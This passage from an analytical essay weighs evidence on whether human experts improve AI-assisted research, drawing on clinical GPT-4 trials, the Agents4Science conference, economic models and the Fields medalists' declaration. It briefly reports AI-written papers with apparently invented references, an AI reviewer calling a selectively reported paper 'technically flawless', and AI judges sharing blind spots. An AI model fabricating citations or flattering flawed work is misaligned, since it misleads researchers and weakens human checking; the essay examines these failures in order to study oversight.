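| Only when the model is wrong | 6 of 6 | 0 of 16 | 96% |

The final accuracy is 90 percent, plus one point for each wrong answer the expert corrects, minus one for each right answer the expert makes wrong. Oversight therefore helps only if the expert is right more than half the time when they overrule the model. The model is right in 16 of the 22 disagreements, so an expert who always trusts their own opinion will be wrong in most of them.

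When the expert and the model disagree, the expert must be able to tell, case by case, which of them is right. Knowing that the model is generally more reliable isn't enough, because an expert who relies on that will always choose the model and contribute nothing. Evidence about the particular question helps, such as a failed test or a fact about the dataset that the model missed. Someone like Ana, the amateur with the swift records, who had no such evidence, would do best never to overrule a model this accurate.

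Overseers can also add more if their errors differ from the model's. However well an expert judges disagreements with the model, they can't fix the 4 answers that both got wrong, because nothing alerts them to those errors. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the same 72 student data analyses. One AI reviewer raised six or seven major points per project that the human reviewer had not, and the human raised five to nine that no AI reviewer had. Some of the AI's points may have been wrong, but the human and AI reviewers were clearly looking at different things.

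Using several AI models is a poor substitute for this variety. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A person who makes different errors might add more than a tenth model would, even if that person is less accurate than any of the nine.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Medicine has the best trials of experts who oversee a model that may be better than they are. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the median score was 76 percent for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74 percent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors with access to it, like many novices in the biology trial, did worse than the model did on its own.

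The trial doesn't show why they didn't benefit. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Only the last two would be failures of oversight, and nobody tested these explanations. The true effect of access to GPT-4 could also range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.

Later trials are more favourable. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial where 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that in the earlier diagnosis trial, doctors with GPT-4 were slightly quicker than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors who benefited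 were those who took time to weigh the model's advice, but the two trials also differed in other ways.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, tested a different way for clinicians and AI to work together. The clinician and the AI each diagnosed the case independently. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both views. The summary directs the clinician's attention to the disagreements, where oversight can help. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for clinicians with only the usual resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who worked with it, but there is no sign that they improved on the AI.

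A model's help may also make experience matter less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. At first, the least experienced did worse than the specialists. After everyone saw the model's suggestions, the differences between levels were no longer statistically significant. With seven doctors at each level, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

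All these trials used written cases with answers that experts had already agreed on. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that followed 9,691 real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of the patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustments, the estimate favoured AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that even excellent advice could have prevented few failures.

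### Learning when to trust the model

Overseers may get better if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn where the AI was reliable. Experiments that gave this feedback tended to have better results. When the AI explained its answers, people and AI together did better than either alone if people also got feedback, and worse if they didn't. A persuasive explanation may make a wrong answer harder to notice unless the reader has learned from experience when to doubt the AI. The reanalysis compares different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

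Researchers get feedback much faster in some fields than in others. A mathematician who overrules a model about a step in a formal proof can use Lean to check who was right within minutes, but an economist who overrules one about which variables to control for may never find out. If the reanalysis is correct, experts in fields with slow feedback will take longer to become good at overseeing AI.

### A conference for AI authors

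Experts rejected the two papers that unsupervised agents wrote for the NeurIPS experiment, but there were no supervised versions for comparison. The Agents4Science conference, in October 2025, had papers with every degree of human involvement. The organizers required an AI as the main author and allowed people as co-authors. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report asking the human co-authors to estimate the AI's share of the work at four stages: hypothesis, design, analysis and writing.

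Three AI reviewers graded 253 complete submissions, human experts read the best 79, and the organizers accepted 48. Papers in which AI had done at least 95 percent of every stage made up 23.3 percent of submissions but only 14.9 percent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that people tended to be more involved in the better work.

The evidence for this is thin. The percentages correspond to about 59 submissions and 7 accepted papers. If human involvement made no difference, about 11 would have been accepted, and a result as low as 7 would occur roughly one time in ten. In a broader comparison, papers in which AI had done more than half of every stage made up nearly the same percentage of submissions (56.7 percent) as of accepted papers (55.3 percent). The co-authors also estimated AI's share of the work themselves. People who put more work into a paper may simply have chosen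 a better project, and the conference recorded how much they contributed but not how much they knew about the subject.

Human co-authors could have improved many submissions without deep expertise. An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56 percent of them, and anyone can look up a reference with a search engine. Judging quality was harder, even for the AI reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23 out of 6, while GPT-5 gave 2.30. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", which would have encouraged a novice to submit it, but the human reviewer suspected that it reported only the positive results.

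### What researchers say they need

Researchers mostly say that expertise is essential. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 papers from 2022 to 2025 and collected the skills they described as necessary. Domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs came first with 123 mentions, compared with 55 for deciding when to use AI and 38 for writing good prompts.

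The exact counts don't mean much, because Ribeiro and colleagues may have counted some passages twice. They added their own tally to one by an AI tool that had read 17 papers, without removing duplicates. The category also combines checking sources with subject expertise, although a person can check a source without knowing the subject.

Even a perfect count of papers that recommend expertise would be weaker evidence than a trial, because a paper can recommend expertise without comparing people who have it with people who don't. Most of the people who write such papers are experts and may overestimate what their own checking adds. If 40 papers repeat the same plausible assumption, they support it little more than one paper does.

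The organizers of Brodeur's trial interviewed 25 participants in April 2025. Members of the AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but those teams had taken 93 minutes on average to reproduce a study, compared with 82 minutes for teams without AI.

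## Will experts still be needed as models improve?

The trials of expert oversight tested particular models, some of which were out of date within two years. Predicting what experts will add to better models requires a theory of how expertise and AI combine, and economists have proposed several.

### A project with five stages

Suppose a research project has five stages: choosing the question, stating it, steering the work, carrying it out and checking the result. If a failure at any stage ruins the project and the stages fail independently, the project's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage.

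An AI handles the first four stages. A novice checks the result properly 50 percent of the time, and an expert 90 percent of the time. The table shows what the expert adds as the AI improves.

| AI's chance of success at each of the first four stages | Checking without the expert | Project succeeds without the expert | Project succeeds with the expert | Expert adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Novice, 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
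| 0.95 | Novice, 0.5 | 0.407 | 0.733 | 0.326 |
| 0.95 | AI, 0.9 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0 |

Expertise complements AI until AI takes over the last stage, which is checking. With the weak AI, the expert adds little because most projects fail before anyone checks them. With the better AI, the same expert adds 13 times as much. Once the AI learns to check as well as the expert does, the expert adds nothing.

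How much an expert adds therefore depends heavily on which stages AI improves at first. Suppose AI improves at all five stages together, with a chance of success q at each, and the novice leaves the checking to the AI. The expert then adds q⁴ × (0.9 − q). This gain rises from 0.025 when q is 0.5 to a peak of about 0.048 when q is 0.72, then falls to zero when q reaches 0.9. The large gain of 0.326 appears only if AI's checking lags far behind its work at the other stages.

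Economists call this kind of model an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer introduced it in 1993. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), used it to argue that automating some steps in a process raises the value of the human steps that remain. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that people can also move their time to those steps. An expert who used to spend two hours on each of five stages can spend all ten on checking once the other four are automated, and will probably check better.

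They also find that automation can come in jumps even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes how worthwhile it is to automate others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) similarly finds that the gains from automating neighbouring steps in a workflow arrive only once AI can handle several in a row. An expert's advantage could therefore grow for years and then disappear quickly.

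The five-stage model leaves out repeated attempts. When each of the first four stages has a 0.5 chance of success, all four succeed in one attempt out of 16. But if a perfect checker can reject failures with no effort, an AI that makes 40 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Easy checking can therefore make up for weak work at other stages, which may be one reason AI has advanced so fast in mathematics. It doesn't help when the question is badly stated, because all 40 attempts will then answer the wrong question.

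### Which tasks carry the expertise

Some stages of a project take much more knowledge than others. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation makes workers' expertise more valuable when it removes the easy tasks in a job and less valuable when it removes the hard ones.

Autor and Thompson's main example compares two kinds of clerk who lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled parts of their work, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, typical real pay for accounting clerks in the United States rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Pay for inventory clerks fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million. When a job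 gets harder, fewer people can do it and they earn more. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations.

Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example, according to MIT Sloan. Drivers used to need detailed knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation replaced that knowledge, so wages fell and many more people became drivers.

Research could go either way. If AI takes over coding and literature searches and leaves people to judge whether a result means anything, researchers will resemble accounting clerks. But finding proofs was the most expert part of many mathematicians' work. Before there was an answer to check, Liam Price only had to paste an Erdős problem into ChatGPT, which almost anybody could do.

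Autor and Thompson's theory fits research only where AI is reliable enough to leave unchecked, or where a proof checker like Lean does the checking, because it assumes that once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it. This is nearly true of navigation, since a driver can follow directions without knowing the streets, but much less true of research. When an agent analyses histone marks with an unsuitable setting, catching the mistake takes the same knowledge as doing the analysis.

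### Genius in unlimited supply

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) assume that AI is already that reliable. Their model places questions along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer and become less accurate with distance, until they do better not to answer. Human geniuses can work out an exact answer to any question, but more distant questions take more effort. AI geniuses can do the same with more effort than humans, and their number is unlimited.

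The table works this out for one choice of costs. A value of 1 is a perfect answer that took no effort.

| Distance from what is known | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius | Human genius's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A routine worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q at distance d, up to the limit q. An answer from a human genius or an AI is worth 1 − ηd², where η, the cost of effort, is larger for the AI. Here q is 0.4, and η is 1 for the human and 2 for the AI.

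At first, organizations keep giving routine workers the same questions, and human geniuses move to the least familiar ones. Once managers can reassign everything, AI takes all the routine work, unless it is very inefficient. The few human geniuses keep the least familiar questions, where their lead over AI is largest. Competence would then lose its value before mastery does, although it was nearly as useful as mastery to users of Claude Code.

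Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is never more efficient than human geniuses, which is why the geniuses keep their lead. If the two were equally efficient, the last column would be zero everywhere. If AI were more efficient, the column would be negative, and most negative at the far end, where the humans are supposed to work. The assumption looks weak, at least for proving theorems, since AI settled so many famous open problems in 2026.

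The model also has nobody checking answers, because every genius's answer is exact. It does have a manager, who knows how far each question lies from existing knowledge and sends it to the right worker. In practice, that takes expertise. DeepMind's team spent more effort finding out whether Erdős problems already had solutions than on any other part of its project.

### Checking as the scarce input

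Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from the opposite assumption, that AI's answers are cheap to produce and often wrong in ways that are hard to see. They predict that the economy's main constraint will be how much people can check. People would say what they want, machines would do it, and people would verify the result and take responsibility for it. Applied to research, this means experts would still direct and check the work but would no longer carry it out.

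In their model, the cost of checking is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the work is right, divided by the checker's experience. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Suppose a novice would need ten hours to check an analysis and charges $30 an hour, or $300 in total. An expert with ten times the experience needs one hour and charges $100. If checking is worth at most $200 to the client, only the expert is worth hiring. But if demand pushes the expert's wage up to $400 an hour, neither is worth hiring, and the client may use the analysis unchecked.

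Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen often. The client benefits from the cheap analysis, while other people bear much of the harm if it is wrong. Meanwhile, the number of tasks AI can do grows faster than the number people can afford to check.

Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker will share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so errors will get through while confidence rises. They assume a large penalty for this in their equations but don't measure it. The panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes supports their argument, and any tendency of models to favour their own output would too. However, in the Annals project, models caught mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

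Proof assistants are a counterexample to the theory, because they check even very long proofs quickly and no expert has to read the steps. The theory is more convincing for subjects such as economics, where researchers find out slowly, if ever, whether a claim is true.

### Is the advantage only temporary?

Experts may be training their own replacements. Whenever an expert corrects a model's answer or scores its work, the developer can use that feedback to train the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Refusing to take part doesn't help, because another expert with similar knowledge will accept the fee.

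Events in 2026 also support the view that the advantage is temporary. In February, OpenAI's staff were still suggesting strategies to a model, and by October almost every new result from the company came from a single prompt. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain fundamentally limited in other respects. If AI improves as much at choosing questions and checking results as it has at proving, experts will have no part left in the five-stage project.

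A common reply is that people must still say what they want from research. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, defend a strong version of this view. They imagine an AI that can predict people's values perfectly and compare it to a machine that can predict an election. Announcing the predicted winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Similarly, they argue, people should decide which questions science pursues, even if an AI could predict what they would decide.

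This secures a role for people, but not necessarily for experts. Ana, the amateur with the swift records, has as much right as an ornithologist to say what interests her. She stated her question badly, but a better model might prompt her to specify whether she meant the first swift or the typical one, which she could do without training.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) doubts that what people want to find out can be separated so neatly from what they already know. He argues that people who don't understand a subject well enough can't work out what to ask about it. An ornithologist might want to ask a different question that Ana would never have thought of, rather than a more precise version of hers. A model could suggest that question too. Somebody would still have to see why it was worth asking, though a good explanation from the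 model might be enough to show them.

### Results that nobody understands

In all these arguments, expertise is a way to get results. Some researchers value understanding for its own sake, and for them a perfect AI wouldn't remove the need for experts.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on 11 September 2026. They accept that models can solve major open problems, but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal", which is conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). The group wrote the declaration within a week because the matter seemed urgent (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). More than 7,000 people had signed it within days.

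The Chinese business outlet 第一财经, in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), summarizes the reasoning behind a declaration by 25 Fields medalists. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new method, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying it until students could learn it. If companies produce true-or-false verdicts faster than anyone can understand them, a solved problem no longer indicates that anybody has learned anything. The declaration also complains of rushed announcements that leave no time to extract the new ideas or cite earlier work.

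Not everyone was persuaded, and Gowers, who has a Fields Medal himself, didn't sign. Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have judged mathematicians by their publication lists for decades. He finds it strange to reward output and then object when machines produce it efficiently.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote the other essay in Proofs and Prompts, and his objection goes further. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so he thinks they can also build on machine proofs that a computer has verified. He calls understanding a luxury "in some sense". Finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, but now anyone can do it by satellite without expertise, and nobody regrets the change.

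Nguyen is right that a result can be useful before anyone understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge. But Nguyen's satellite example is weaker, because the system's engineers understand it and can repair it, even if the person with the phone can't. Heidari and Mohseni accept relying on a human expert because somebody in the community still understands the subject and can answer questions about it, which isn't true when only an AI has the answer.

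Their framework, published in October 2026, assumes that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists. They argue that science should still give people a lasting, shared understanding of the world, and they propose two conditions for handing a task to AI:

- The scientific community can still understand, defend and challenge the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so.
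- Accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

They also distinguish *verified* findings from *understood* ones. A machine-checked proof that no person can explain is verified but not understood. People may use such a proof, but papers that report or rely on it should say that nobody can explain it. Funders should pay researchers to explain such findings, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm.

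Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for valuing understanding: it is worthwhile in itself, it lets people notice and correct failures, and a society can't govern itself if it doesn't understand what it is doing. Someone who cares only about results has to accept just the second reason. That reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that it would matter less if people could verify that AI shared their aims. The other two reasons would still hold if AI were perfect, but they rest on values that a patient waiting for a drug may not put first. Heidari and Mohseni also admit that explaining results that already work takes time away from finding new ones.

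If they are right, experts are part of what research is supposed to produce. Anyone who understands a field well enough to explain and challenge its results is an expert in it, even if a machine found them.

### Where would the next experts come from?

Both checking and understanding depend on a supply of trained people. Gowers watched ChatGPT solve Nathanson's problems and judged the result a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis in combinatorics. Supervisors used to start students on fairly gentle open problems, and papers like Nathanson's were a good source of them. Now that models can solve such problems, a beginner has to prove something a model can't.

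Gowers qualifies this by pointing out that students can use models too, so they need only achieve something the model couldn't manage alone. He still recommends struggling with hard problems, because it gives an insight into problem-solving that reading solutions doesn't. He expects people who have solved hard problems themselves to be better at solving them with AI, just as good programmers are better at programming with it. This is plausible, but it's an opinion he hasn't tested.

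Students can also work on a problem that a model has already solved, just as they do exercises with known answers, but they lose the encouragement of being first. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) quotes a student who used to be motivated but now says, "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all." In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) reports several messages from students who no longer know whether to pursue a career in mathematics, and advises them to carry on. These accounts don't show how many students are leaving, but students' decisions about whether to stay will affect the number of experts years from now.

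Catalini and colleagues call the loss of beginners' work the missing junior loop. In their model, the expertise people gain is study multiplied by practice, each raised to some power. If the two matter equally, four units of study and four of practice produce √(4 × 4) = 4 units of expertise. Cutting practice to one unit halves this, and with no practice a person gains nothing, however much they study. Existing expertise also fades, so a field that trained nobody and lost 5 percent of its expertise a year would lose half in about 14 years. This loss would be serious if AI still needed checking by then, but otherwise harmless.

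The formula is an assumption, and practice doesn't have to come from paid work. Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI could provide realistic simulations, which might give people better practice than ordinary jobs do. Experiments can test whether people learn while using AI.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a trial with programmers who were learning to use an unfamiliar software library. According to Heidari and Mohseni, those who had AI assistance saved no significant amount of time, and they later understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors in code. The last result is especially troubling because checking research depends on finding errors. The trial fits the experiment in which two designers handed in complete data analyses and scored zero for understanding them. But it covered only one library, so it can't show the effects of using AI throughout several years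 of training.

Heidari and Mohseni recommend that beginners do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent at them, and then rely on it more. They make an exception for using AI as a tutor, since students can learn from its explanations.

People who already have a skill might also lose it by leaving the work to AI. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) cites the survey but cautions that it doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. The workers judged their own effort, and someone who stops checking routine emails may still be able to check them. A better test would measure how well specialists work without AI before and after a long period of using it.

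### Verification debt

AI can produce claims faster than people can examine them, even when there are plenty of experts. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the resulting backlog *verification debt*, meaning the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim, method or result.

An unchecked idea becomes a debt only when somebody builds on it. When Ana's agent proposed filling three missing years with records from a neighbouring city, she could have noted this as a guess without creating a debt. Once she calculated a trend from those records, the trend depended on the guess. If she then asked the agent to explain the trend by warmer springs, the explanation would depend on the guess too.

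Each unchecked claim that adds to the debt may well be sound. But if a conclusion rests on ten such claims, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 percent. The probabilities multiply, which is also why one weak stage does so much damage in the five-stage project.

Celik and Al-Hashimi identify two causes. AI generates claims faster than people can evaluate them, and evaluating them can take more knowledge and attention than people have. A short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. Their example of the problem across a whole field is OpenAI's October release, which contained more than 700 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of the entries. Mathematicians were still working through the company's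 long Navier–Stokes manuscript from a month earlier.

Their remedy is a map of the project that records every important claim, who or what proposed it, what it depends on, and whether anyone has checked it. If an assumption is wrong, the researchers can find everything that depends on it. Before an important decision, such as starting an expensive experiment, they must check the claims it depends on or have a named person accept the risk. Checking everything would halt research, so claims that affect no decision can wait.

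Celik and Al-Hashimi propose this but report no trial of it. AI could draw up most of the map, but they want human experts to decide which claims count as checked. They note that an expert may need only minutes to assess a claim that takes a novice days. The map would have shown Ana that her trend depended on the neighbouring city's records, but she would still have needed someone who knew that swifts arrive there later.
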